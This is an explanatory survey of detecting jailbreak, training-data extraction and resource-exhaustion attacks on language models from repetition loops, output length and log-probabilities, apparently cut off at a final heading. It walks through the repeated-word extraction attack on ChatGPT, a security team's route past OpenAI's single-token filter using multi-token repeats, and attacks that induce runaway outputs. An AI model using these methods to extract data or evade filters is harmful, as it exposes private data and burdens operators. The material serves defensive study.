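# Detecting jailbreak attempts from repetition loops, output length and other token-level anomalies

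## What is being detected, and how a detector is scored

Companies that run large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building a weapon or stalking a person. A jailbreak attempt is a prompt written to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. The jailbreak is successful if the model produces that content. Common tricks include asking the model to play a character who has no rules, forbidding it to apologise or decline, writing the request in a cipher, and adding a string of odd characters that a program has tuned to prevent a refusal.

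An operator can catch jailbreak attempts by having a second model read every prompt and reply. This requires extra computation for each request, and the second model can recognize only the kinds of harm its training covered. Other signals can be collected during generation with little extra computation. An output may fall into a repetition loop, in which the same sequence repeats until something stops it. It may show a length spike, meaning it is far longer than usual for the service or the account. Or the model generating it may assign its words lower probabilities than those of a normal reply. Any of these signals could justify an alarm if it appeared often enough in attacks and rarely enough in ordinary use.

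### How a model generates text and how it stops

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: token j gets exp(l_j) / Σ_k exp(l_k). The serving software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole output o given a prompt x as the product of these steps:

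P(o | x) = p(o₁ | x) · p(o₂ | x, o₁) · … · p(o_m | x, o₁, …, o_(m−1))

Software usually stores the logarithm of each factor, called the log-probability, so that it can add these values instead of multiplying probabilities. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for developers, includes the sample reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" The first token has a log-probability of −0.317, which is a probability of 73%, and the second most likely token, "Hi", has a probability of 27%. The log-probabilities of all nine tokens in the reply sum to −0.41, so this exact wording had a probability of about two in three.

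The research often uses two summary measures, perplexity and entropy. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. It is 1.05 for the sample reply, close to the minimum of 1, and is high for text to which the model assigns low probability. Some filters apply the same measure to the incoming prompt. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty at a single position, and is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the possible next tokens. It is fairly high at the start of the sample, where "Hello" and "Hi" are both likely, and almost zero two tokens later, where " How" has nearly all the probability.

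The output ends when the software picks a special end-of-sequence token, which it selects from the vocabulary in the same way as any other token. After "Hello!" in the sample, this token is the second most likely to come next, with a probability of roughly 1 in 57,000, so in principle the reply could have stopped there. If the software keeps picking other tokens, something outside the model has to end the output, usually a length cap that the customer sets per request or the provider sets per model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model page for the company's flagship, lists a cap of 128,000 output tokens. The text may also fill the context window, the most the model can take in at once, or a server may time out and drop the connection. A loop that persists therefore tends to cause a length spike as well, so the two signals are far from independent.

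### What an operator can record, and through which interface

An operator can record four things about each response: the number of output tokens, the reason generation stopped, any repeated sequences, and the log-probabilities. Anyone who has the text can measure repetition by counting how many of its runs of, say, ten tokens have appeared earlier in it. The other three depend on the operator's access to the model. A company that runs the model on its own machines can log everything, including the full probability distribution over the vocabulary at every step. A business that uses a model through a commercial API gets only what the provider chooses to return.

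Token counts and stop reasons are easy to get. OpenAI returns the total number of output tokens and, separately, how many of them went into reasoning before the visible answer. The split matters for any length alarm because a hard but innocent question can produce a short answer and a very large total. OpenAI's stop reason shows whether a reply stopped naturally, hit the output cap, or had material removed by a content filter, but it uses the same value for a natural stop and for a stop string supplied by the customer. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values, including one for the cap, one for a full context window, and "refusal", which safety classifiers return along with the policy category that triggered them. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists the values for Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out models, including separate ones for guardrail intervention and filtered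 content.

Timeouts are harder to detect from outside. Anthropic reports failed requests as errors, which carry no stop reason. OpenAI warns that if a streamed response is interrupted, the customer may not receive the final message, which contains the token counts. A length alarm that relies on those counts may therefore miss the runaway outputs it is meant to catch, unless the operator also counts tokens as they arrive.

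Log-probabilities are the hardest input to get. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, say that most commercial interfaces provide them, and cite OpenAI. OpenAI still offers them for up to 20 candidate tokens per position. But in *Using GPT-6*, the guide to its current model family, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless reasoning effort is set to "none". The two strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, don't have that option, so their customers can't get log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return them with reasoning switched off.

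A 2025 edition of Anthropic's documentation for its OpenAI-compatible interface lists the log-probability parameter as ignored. The evidence for Google is limited. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the Gemini interface rejected requests for log-probabilities, but the report concerns Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model.

Even when a customer can get log-probabilities, some of the values may be unusable. If the chosen token is not among the 20 most likely, OpenAI returns −9999 instead of its log-probability. One such value in a 100-token reply lowers the average by about 100 and makes the perplexity meaningless. This affects the unlikely tokens that an anomaly detector looks for. In practice, only the provider and people who run open models can use detectors that need the whole distribution.

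### Four things an anomaly might indicate

A detector's alarm could indicate a jailbreak attempt, a successful jailbreak, an attempt to extract training data, or a resource-exhaustion attack. In an extraction attempt, someone tries to make the model recite text it memorised, which may include private details. One way to do this is to cause divergence, in which the model leaves its assigned task and produces unrelated text after many repeats of a token. A resource-exhaustion attack is a prompt meant to make the model generate as much as possible, to raise the operator's costs or slow the service for others. Neither extraction nor exhaustion requires a request for harmful content.

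A detector built for one of these can be useless for another. An alarm on replies that hit the length cap should catch resource exhaustion, but a jailbroken model can give dangerous instructions in 200 tokens and stop normally. A classifier for harmful content is unlikely to flag a model counting upwards for 100,000 tokens, or a memorised postal address. Rubenbauer and colleagues' detector, SENTRY, examines only the first ten tokens of a reply, so it takes little compute but cannot detect a loop that begins at token 500.

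The difference between an attempted jailbreak and a successful one is easier to miss, and it probably matters more for reading the literature. SENTRY's score is a weighted average of the negative log-probabilities of the ten tokens, with more weight on tokens whose removal changes the meaning of the sentence. A high score is supposed to signal an attack. On Falcon3 7B, a small open model, none of the 50 jailbreak prompts succeeded. The replies to them had a typical score of 0.09 (the mean of the middle half of scores), against 0.21 for replies to harmless prompts. When a model recognises a forbidden request, it gives a stock refusal and assigns its tokens high probability, which lowers the score. An alarm on high scores would therefore have missed nearly all the failed attempts on this model.

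Rubenbauer and colleagues say that refused attempts are not their main concern, since the model has already dealt with them. Candogan and colleagues build their attack sets only from prompts that had worked. Both choices are reasonable if the aim is to stop harmful output, but they are less helpful to an operator who wants to find an account that has failed forty times today and may succeed on the next try. A detection rate from either paper does not apply to that task.

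A provider's own refusal flag isn't enough to identify refusals either. Anthropic's "refusal" stop reason records that a safety classifier intervened. If the model itself declines in ordinary words, the response presumably gets a normal stop reason. Refused responses also aren't always short, because classifiers can intervene midway. According to Anthropic's 2025 guide to streaming refusals, customers pay for the output up to that point.

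### The measures, on 1,000 responses

Take a service with 1,000 responses and a detector meant to catch successful jailbreaks. The counts are invented.

| Kind of response | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Refused jailbreak attempts | 150 | 3 | 147 |
| Ordinary answers | 800 | 80 | 720 |
| All | 1,000 | 123 | 877 |

The base rate is the share of traffic that is attacks (here 50 in 1,000, or 5%). The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of non-attacks that it flags (83 of 950, or 8.7%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks (40 of 123, or 33%). About two in three alarms are therefore false, even though the detector catches most attacks and flags fewer than one in ten other responses.

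Some papers report F1, which combines precision and recall in one number. It is twice the true positives divided by the sum of the misses, the false alarms and twice the true positives. Here that is 80 / (10 + 83 + 80), or 0.46.

These figures are all calculated at one threshold. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator sets how high it must be to trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen non-attack, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one attack and one non-attack. If the detector output only a yes or a no, the attack would score higher in 34,680 pairs and tie in 11,990, for an AUC of 0.86.

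Precision depends on the base rate, but recall, false-positive rate and AUC do not. If the number of successful jailbreaks falls from 50 to 5 and the other responses stay the same, the detector catches 4 of the 5, so its recall is unchanged. Its precision drops from 33% to under 5%, because there are now only 4 true alarms and still 83 false ones. Attacks may be even rarer in real traffic, so a paper that tests on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts can report much higher precision than the detector would have in deployment.

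### Compared with what?

The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a non-attack. Researchers sometimes compare jailbroken answers with refusals, sometimes with ordinary answers, sometimes with a mixture. The same detector on the same 1,000 responses then gets different marks:

| Comparison group | False-positive rate | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused attempts only | 2% | 93% | 0.89 |
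| Ordinary answers only | 10% | 33% | 0.85 |
| Both | 8.7% | 33% | 0.86 |

If the operator instead counts every attempt as an attack, including the refused ones, there are 200 attacks. The detector flags 43 of them, so recall falls from 80% to about 22%. The first row alone would make the detector look nearly ready for use.

Real results show the same dependence. Rubenbauer and colleagues set SENTRY's threshold at the 75th percentile of the scores for harmless prompts, so by design it flags about a quarter of them. The share of refusals it flags depends on the model. On Llama 2 the threshold is 0.20, and three quarters of the replies to plainly harmful prompts, all of them refusals, score 0.02 or less. On Llama 3.1 the threshold is 0.24, but a quarter of the replies to such prompts score 0.30 or more, and 94% of the replies are refusals. Precision was 0.76 on Llama 2 and 0.62 on Llama 3.1,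 with recall above 90% on both. Harmless prompts cause about a dozen false alarms on each model, so most of the extra ones on Llama 3.1 must come from refusals.

The share of harmless prompts that a detector flags can also depend on the kind of prompt. Candogan and colleagues tested several detectors on two sets of harmless prompts: AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, and QNLI, which asks whether a given sentence answers a given question. One detector was a version of SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that garbles each prompt in ten different ways and takes a majority vote on whether the model refuses. On the open model Vicuna, it flagged 12.5% of the AlpacaEval prompts and 46% of the QNLI prompts.

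SENTRY may have a similar problem. For Llama 3 8B, Rubenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 0.21 using 50 harmless prompts written by another language model. When they scored about 2,000 prompts from a public set of conversations, the middle half of the harmless ones averaged 0.24. At that threshold, the detector would probably flag around half of the harmless prompts in the larger set, about twice the share it was designed to flag. This seems worrying, though they read the 0.24 average as a sign that the small sample generalises fairly well.

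## Repeated-word attacks on ChatGPT and the provider's response

In the best-documented attack on a live service that involved a repetition loop, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. As they report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, it repeated the word several hundred times and then produced other text, some of which matched its training data word for word. OpenAI responded with filters and a timeout. A security team at Dropbox tested these measures over the next few months and published a dated record of what it saw. The models involved, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date, but researchers have since tried the same attack on newer models.

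### The attack and what it extracted

Nasr and colleagues attacked gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sold through its API. They first adapted an older extraction method, which prompts a model with random snippets of web text and collects the continuations. Only 0.02% of the 50 million output tokens belonged to a passage copied from known web text, against at least 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation. Chat training seemed to have stopped the model from reproducing its training data, but prompting it to repeat a word made it do so at about 150 times the usual rate. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' post for general readers, reports that over 5% of the output was copied in their strongest configuration. Much of the other text after the repetition was nonsense.

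OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers needed another way to tell memorised text from invented text. They combined four public collections of training text, totalling 9 terabytes, and built a suffix array, a sorted index for looking up any string quickly. They counted an output as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens of it appeared in the combined text. To choose that length, they compared news articles with an older data set. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled this to be safe. They also discarded low-entropy matches, such as lists of numbers or runs of blank space, which a looping model could easily produce by chance.

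This method probably undercounts. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs and found 150, while the 9-terabyte collection contained only 70.

The researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages with $200 of queries. The longest ran to over 4,000 characters, and 93% of the passages appeared only once, so the model was not just repeating a few of them. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal details and found that 16.9% contained memorised ones, such as phone numbers and email addresses. They thought an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte, but this assumes that the amount extracted from ChatGPT would grow with the number of queries as it had for a much smaller open model.

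The attackers were trying to extract data, and their prompts openly asked ChatGPT to repeat a word. Since the loop was predictable from the prompt, the case is weak evidence about whether loops can expose attackers who hide their aims.

### Longer loops, fewer leaks

Only words that form a single token in the model's vocabulary made ChatGPT diverge. When given a word of more than one token, ChatGPT either kept repeating the word or declined the request as unproductive. Among single-token words, the most effective one produced training data 164 times as often as the least effective.

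Nasr and colleagues measured how the probability of repeating a word once more changed with its length in tokens and the number of repeats so far. They used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because the chat model did not return probabilities. For single-token words, the probability fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repeats. For words of two or three tokens, it was still above 99% after several thousand. The researchers had no firm explanation, but they suspected that a long run of one token affects the model much as the marker between training documents does.

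These results complicate the use of loop length as an alarm. In these experiments, the loops that ran for thousands of tokens leaked no training data, while the loops that did leak it ended on their own after a few hundred. An alarm set at 1,000 repeats would have caught the first group and missed the second. An alarm set at 100 would have caught most of both, often before any training data appeared, but it couldn't have distinguished between them. It would also have flagged a user who just wanted a word repeated 100 times.

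### OpenAI's filters

The researchers noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 and realised on 31 July that the output matched public training data. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the usual 90-day disclosure period. Other people had come across the same behaviour in early August without recognising the text as training data.

By the time of publication, the attack no longer worked reliably on the ChatGPT website. A reporter tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* and got a denial. Within days, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service*, such requests triggered a warning about violating OpenAI's rules. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* reports the same warning in its own test and adds that OpenAI's terms did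 not explicitly prohibit the request. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why* relays a Business Insider test in which the model itself declined in ordinary words.

According to Mezha.Media's summary of 404 Media's report, ChatGPT repeated the word several dozen times before the warning appeared. OpenAI may therefore have been checking the output as the model generated it, with a threshold well below the few hundred repeats at which the model tended to diverge. But a slow check on the prompt would have looked the same to the user.

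The API had a different safeguard, and the evidence for it is better. In the Dropbox team's account, *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) say that OpenAI began to reject API prompts containing many repeats of a single token around the time the paper came out. Their first dated example of a rejection is from 4 January 2024. The filter blocked these prompts before the model generated anything, so there was no output loop to detect.

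The filter closely followed the published finding and checked only for repeated single tokens. In early January, the Dropbox team found that it let through prompts with repeated multi-token sequences, and that some of these also made the models diverge. GPT-3.5 produced sentences from the manual of a public software tool, and GPT-4 produced a passage from Genesis.

This evidence of memorisation is fairly weak by the standard of the earlier paper. The four sentences from the manual had matches of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens, so none reached the 50-token threshold. The Genesis passage was close to a modern translation but not identical, and the model did not produce it every time. Still, over 100 matching tokens from one manual are hard to attribute to chance, and OpenAI confirmed both findings as extraction vulnerabilities.

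Dropbox's result also seems to contradict the finding that multi-token words never cause divergence. The most likely explanation is that Nasr and colleagues tested whether the model would keep repeating a word in its own output, while the Dropbox team put thousands of repeats into the prompt. The Dropbox team also found one of its sequences by chance and wrote a script to search for others, so sequences that work may be uncommon.

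When a prompt contains many repeats of a word, the model can start looping without being asked to. In an experiment from October 2023, before the filter, the Dropbox team placed one word 16,000 times between two ordinary questions. GPT-3.5 ignored the first question and repeated one short sentence until it reached the token limit. In one of the January tests, GPT-4 recited several Bible passages and then got stuck on a single verse. An output monitor would have detected these loops, but the operator could have learned as much sooner by counting words in the prompt.

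Breitenbach and Wood reported the gap to OpenAI on 24 January 2024, and by 29 January the API was also rejecting multi-token repeats. This fix addressed only one form of the attack. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* had warned that filtering repeated words blocks a particular exploit without fixing the underlying weaknesses, which are that the model memorises text and can diverge.

### A request that ran for ten minutes

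The Dropbox team also reported that these prompts could be expensive. In December 2023 and January 2024, some requests for GPT-4 to repeat a short phrase forever ran until the connection closed after ten minutes. One such prompt, only eight tokens long, returned just an error when the team sent it without streaming. When the team streamed the reply, saving each token as it arrived, it collected more than 10,700 tokens, all repeating the phrase.

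At about 18 tokens a second, filling the model's 32,000-token context window would have taken around half an hour, as Breitenbach and Wood estimated. They could not tell whether the model kept generating after the connection closed. They treated the request as a possible resource-exhaustion attack because anyone could send many such prompts with almost no effort.

The broader filter did not stop this request. On 29 January, the day the team saw that filter working, the same prompt still ran until a new timeout on OpenAI's servers ended it. A filter that counts repeats in the prompt cannot detect a phrase that appears there only once. OpenAI never confirmed the long request as a bug, but the timeout message advised customers to set a lower cap on output tokens.

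The filter was aimed at extraction, while the timeout limited the computing resources a loop could use, regardless of its cause or the user's intent.

### What else the filter rejected

Repetitive prompts can also be harmless, and developers soon complained about the filter. Their posts are undated, but most name GPT-3.5 models. In *Error Code 400 for Repetitive Prompt Patterns*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user had submitted about 100,000 inputs in ten files, and two of the files failed. A few rejected inputs may have been enough to make a file fail, so the filter didn't necessarily reject a fifth of the inputs. Another user traced the error to a word repeated many times in a row in a text for analysis. A third blamed a run of line breaks and full stops.

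Users in another forum thread, *openAI API Error*, reported the same trouble with scraped web pages and long stretches of blank space. One user was transcribing conversations with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. When the signal was weak, Whisper produced long strings of repeated letters and words, which caused the API to refuse to summarise the transcript.

Some users could not tell what they had done wrong. In *Server responded with a status 424 in Azure Open AI*, Yadav describes a search tool for company documents built on Microsoft's hosted version of GPT-3.5. The query "Medical insurance policy" failed with the repetition error, while a full question on the same subject worked. Neither contains any repetition, but the tool adds passages from the documents to each prompt, and the repeated text was probably in one of those.

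The filter was also inconsistent. In *Repetitive prompt error 400*, a developer found that it rejected a very short greeting after about 200 repeats but accepted a slightly longer one repeated 1,000 times.

These complaints don't give a false-positive rate, because only OpenAI knows how many prompts the filter checked and how many of the rejected prompts were attacks. They do show that the filter interrupted ordinary work when programs assembled the prompts, even though its rule had an obvious purpose and looked for something few people would type by hand. OpenAI may still run some version of it. On 29 July 2026, a fault caused a surge of "invalid_prompt" errors, the code the filter had used, for nearly an hour and a half. OpenAI did not identify the check responsible in its notice, *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026).

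### Tests on later models

Nasr and colleagues said their 2023 attack worked on ChatGPT but not on any other production model they had tried. Google has since tested the attack on its own models, using 3,750 prompts built from 125 different single-token characters, according to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite diverged about 69% of the time, and the Gemini 2.5 models about 59%. When the models did not diverge, they had often refused or misunderstood the request. Only about 0.2% of the text after divergence was memorised, and much of that was boilerplate code or web content. Google could compare the output with its real training data, so this figure avoids the undercounting in the ChatGPT study.

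OpenAI's newer models have had less public testing. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-5-mini kept repeating while Gemini 2.5 Flash diverged. The researchers did not try to extract data from either model.

Training data can still be extracted in other ways. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the later peer-reviewed paper, presents two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces an attack that has a similar effect inside the model without repeating a token, so it gets past simple repetition filters, but its success at extracting data has not been measured. *Extracting books from production language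 models* (2026) reports tests of commercial models from August and September 2025 and concludes that copyrighted text was still at risk. GPT-4.1 was more resistant than some models, requiring many more attempts and eventually refusing to continue.

The most useful follow-up for a monitor tested open models, where researchers can see every probability. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) sent 500 repetition prompts to Llama 2 70B, a model without chat training, and it diverged on 390 of them (78%). In their main evaluation, also of 500 outputs, the repetition attack produced verbatim training data in one output (0.2%). If the two sets of prompts behaved alike, an alarm on divergence would have gone off about 390 times for one leak. The attack extracted nothing from three Llama models with chat training.

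Ko and colleagues had much more success with prompts that contained no deliberate repetition. They used a program to find odd-looking strings of tokens that kept the model as uncertain as possible about what came next. These prompts extracted verbatim text in 22.2% of outputs from Llama 2 70B, and even prompts of 20 random tokens did so in 10.8%. The outputs were also less repetitive than those from the repeated-word attack, which often kept repeating whole sentences after the model diverged. A monitor that counts repeats would therefore have mostly flagged the repeated-word attack, which hardly worked.

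Ko and colleagues suggest a different signal, an entropy spike lasting several tokens, which appeared on Llama 2 70B before the model began to recite memorised text. Entropy sometimes rose with nonsense and plain repetition too, but usually less and for a shorter time. They regard the spike as necessary but not sufficient for a leak. They used it to design attacks and did not test it as a detector, so its false-positive rate on ordinary conversations is unknown.

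## Laboratory studies of repetition loops

With open models, researchers can cause a repetition loop on purpose, record the model's internal activity and test ways to stop the loop. Outsiders could only guess what happened inside ChatGPT when it stopped repeating a word and began to recite other text. Most of the attacks in the open-model experiments are resource-exhaustion attacks. The experiments measure fairly precisely how often these attacks succeed and how long the output runs, but they provide much less information about jailbreaks.

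### Why a model starts repeating, and why it sometimes stops

Once a phrase has appeared several times in a model's output, the model is likely to repeat it, and each repeat makes the next more likely. Researchers call this self-reinforcement. It is consistent with the very long loops of multi-token words seen on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If the probability of another repeat stayed at 99%, a loop would last about 100 repeats on average before random sampling broke it, compared with about 1,000 at 99.9%.

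In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) cited earlier work on self-reinforcement and looked for the internal activity that drives repetition. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity at one layer into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They boosted one feature after another, had the model answer questions, and measured how repetitive the answers were.

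Their repeat score is based on the share of a text's tokens that occur more than once. In its simplest form, without extra weight on frequent tokens, "the cat sat on the mat" scores 2/6, or 0.33, because "the" accounts for two of the six words. They called a feature a repetition feature if boosting it produced text with a score of at least 0.4, a threshold based on human judgements. These features often concerned names, times or mathematics.

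In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the three models, the researchers boosted all the repetition features they had found in one late layer. This raised the repetition score on questions that ask for lists from 0.25 to 0.66, while boosting the same number of randomly chosen features raised it only to 0.27. The difference is partly to be expected, because they had selected the repetition features for their effect on the same score. Switching those features off is a better test, and it lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.18. On simple factual questions, switching them off made almost no difference (0.15 to 0.14), probably because there was little repetition to remove.

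Before any intervention, and with no attacker involved, questions that ask for lists scored 0.25 and simple factual questions scored 0.15. A monitor that used this score would therefore respond partly to the type of question.

Self-reinforcement doesn't explain why a model stops repeating a word after hundreds of repetitions. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* attributes the stop to attention sinks. Attention lets each position in a text draw on earlier positions. The first token is usually a sink, meaning it receives far more attention than its meaning would justify, and this seems to help the model write fluently. In Llama 2, the first attention layer marks the first token, and then one or two neurons greatly enlarge the model's internal values for it. Those large values attract attention in later layers.

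The first attention layer in Llama 2 has no direct record of which token came first. Its attention heads tend to attend to tokens that differ from the current one, but the first token can attend only to itself, which marks it as the first. The last token in a long run of copies is in nearly the same situation, because almost everything it can attend to is a copy of itself. If a text contains 20 ordinary tokens followed by 1,000 copies of one token, and the model spreads its attention evenly, the ordinary tokens receive less than 2% of the attention, and their share approaches zero as the run grows. The researchers prove that in the limit, the model's representation of the last copy becomes the same as its representation of that token alone at the start of a text.

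After enough repeats, the model treats the repeated tokens as if they were all first tokens, and its output diverges. Creating these false attention sinks took from 450 repeats on Llama 1 7B to 4,000 on Llama 3 8B, and some tokens never created them on Llama 2. Holding the relevant neuron at its normal value prevented the effect and changed scores on five standard tests by less than two percentage points.

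This explains how one kind of loop ends, but not how loops begin. One loop can also lead to another. In one example, Llama 1 stopped repeating "poem", wrote about the United States in the 19th century, and then kept repeating two sentences about social change and industrial growth. A monitor would have recorded two loops, which had different causes.

### A rule for finding a loop in text

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, wanted to compare a model's internal activity from one turn of a loop to the next. They first needed to find the repeated unit in the output. Their rule works on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, in a finished output of T tokens:

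1. Start with n = 1 and find every n-gram that occurs at least twice.
2. For each of these, count the tokens that its occurrences cover, counting a token once even if two occurrences overlap on it. Divide by T.
3. If the highest share is above one half, stop and take that n-gram as the repeated unit.
4. Otherwise, increase n by one and try again, up to half the length of the output.

If no n-gram passes, the output has no dominant repeated unit. In symbols, where C(g) is the set of tokens covered by the n-gram g, the rule finds

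n* = min { n : max_g |C(g)| / T > 0.5 }

For example, a 400-token output might contain 100 ordinary tokens and a phrase of five different tokens repeated 60 times. The repeated phrase covers 300 tokens, or 75% of the output. A single token from the phrase covers 15% of the output, a pair covers 30%, three tokens cover 45%, and four cover 60%. The rule therefore flags the output at n = 4, and the search stops before it reaches the whole phrase.

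An alarm works equally well whether the rule reports four tokens or five. The difference could matter for the internal comparison, because Zhang and colleagues use n as the distance between the positions they compare. A distance of four would match up different points in a five-token loop. Their attack samples had cycles of only one or two tokens, so the problem probably had little effect on their results.

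Now suppose a user asks for 100 zeros separated by commas. The reply ends with a full stop, and each zero and punctuation mark is one token, for a total of 200. The zeros cover exactly half the output, which isn't enough. At n = 2, a zero followed by a comma occurs 99 times and covers 198 tokens, or 99%. The rule flags this harmless reply with even more coverage than the five-token loop. (Without the full stop, the zeros alone would cover slightly more than half, and the rule would stop at n = 1.)

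Other harmless outputs can trigger the rule because it requires only two occurrences. A 101-token passage that appears twice in a 400-token reply is enough. A programmer who asks to see code before and after a small change could easily get such a reply. The rule can also miss a real loop that starts late. If a model writes 2,000 useful tokens and then repeats a phrase for 1,500 more, the loop covers only 43% of the output.

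*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure that handles late loops better. It counts the tokens after the last eight-token sequence that hadn't appeared before. In the late-loop example, the count would be close to 1,500. An operator could update this count during generation and stop the model once it passed a limit. The measure would still flag the list of zeros, because the text alone doesn't show whether someone asked for the repetition.

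Zhang and colleagues used their coverage rule as a step in an internal analysis and did not test it as an alarm, so it has no measured false-positive rate. They calculated their reported loop rates by looking for recurring token sequences, following an earlier study, and used a different test to select attack samples.

### Can internal activity distinguish a requested list from a runaway loop?

This distinction can't be made from the text, but it might be possible with access to the model's internals. Each layer of a model adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues' method, Tokenwise Residual Comparison (TRC), compares what a layer adds at one position with what it adds one repetition later. The difference tends to be small in a loop because the model is repeating nearly the same computation.

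TRC then selects the layer where this difference is low relative to normal text and stays steady over the next few layers. This was one of the first four layers for runaway loops, in every attack condition the researchers compared, and a layer near the middle of the network for normal requests. Yao and colleagues had found repetition features in the middle and final layers, so TRC may be detecting an earlier stage of the same process.

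Zhang and colleagues tested whether TRC was simply reacting to repeated words by writing five prompts that asked a model to describe an image and then repeat a word exactly ten times. The internal pattern resembled that of normal requests rather than runaway loops. This is encouraging, but the test was small and used only one 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The repetition was also short. In one printed example, the repeated word makes up only about a third of the output, so even the coverage rule would not have flagged it. A requested list of several hundred identical items would be a harder test and more useful to an operator.

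### Attacks that aim for long outputs

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey resource-exhaustion attacks on language models and other AI systems in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*. They point out that such an attack can leave the answer unchanged. A monitor that checks only the quality of answers may therefore miss it, while one that tracks time, repetition or truncated replies is more likely to catch it.

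The attacks on language models differ in how they lengthen the output, which affects the signal they leave. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Engorgio as an attack that uses direct access to the model to lower the probability of the end-of-sequence token. Its prompts look like gibberish. AutoDoS refines its prompts based on the target's replies and relies on long inputs. LoopLLM, which Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments, is designed to trap the model in a short cycle of tokens. The ReasoningBomb attack uses short, natural questions that lead a model into very long reasoning.

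Lowering the probability of the end-of-sequence token makes the output longer without determining its content, so these attacks can cause a length spike with or without a loop.

Manu and colleagues built a benchmark for attacks in which the attacker can send prompts and read the output but can't look inside the model. Their stronger attack, RL-GOAL, trains a small network to write text that makes the target model's output longer. They trained it against Llama 2 7B, then ran it 1,000 times on each of four models with a cap of 16,384 output tokens. They also ran the models without the added text for comparison.

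| Model | Mean output without attack | Mean output under attack | Reached the cap without attack | Reached the cap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 tokens | 11,061 tokens | 2.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,477 tokens | 8,342 tokens | 0.2% | 28.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,671 tokens | 3,113 tokens | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 369 tokens | 2,055 tokens | 0% | 0% |

The attack lengthened the average output on every model, but an alarm triggered by replies that reach the length cap would have worked on only two. The alarm would never have gone off on Llama 2 13B Chat, even though the average output became more than five times as long. On Pythia, it would have gone off more often without an attack than with one.

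Even on Phi-3-mini, where the alarm works best, most alarms could be false in deployment. If 1% of requests were attacks and these rates held, the alarm would catch 46% of the attacks, but only about 17% of its alarms would be real. The share of ordinary outputs that reached the cap, 2.3%, would probably be lower on a well-run commercial service. These are small open models, and two of them, Llama 2 7B and Pythia, were not trained as chat assistants.

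The benchmark's simpler attack, EOGen, searches for strings of three to seven English words that keep a model writing. With EOGen, 52% of Phi-3-mini's outputs were at least as long as the model's context window, compared with 4% for ordinary instructions, 14% for short strings of random words, and 33% for a prompt that asked the model never to stop.

EOGen worked less well on the other models. On DeepSeek-Coder 7B, 13% of outputs reached the length of the context window with EOGen, compared with 16% with random words, and the average lengths were almost the same. Manu and colleagues say EOGen did better than every comparison on all the models, but their figures for DeepSeek-Coder don't support this.

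Only the length of RL-GOAL's outputs was recorded, so the share that ended in loops is unknown. Zhang and colleagues measured both length and looping for LoopLLM. InstructBLIP 7B, which accepts images as well as text, produced 1,834 tokens on average, about 90% of its 2,048-token cap, and all of its outputs looped. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 1,395 tokens, about a third of its 4,096-token cap, and 32% of its outputs looped.

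### Long reasoning without a loop

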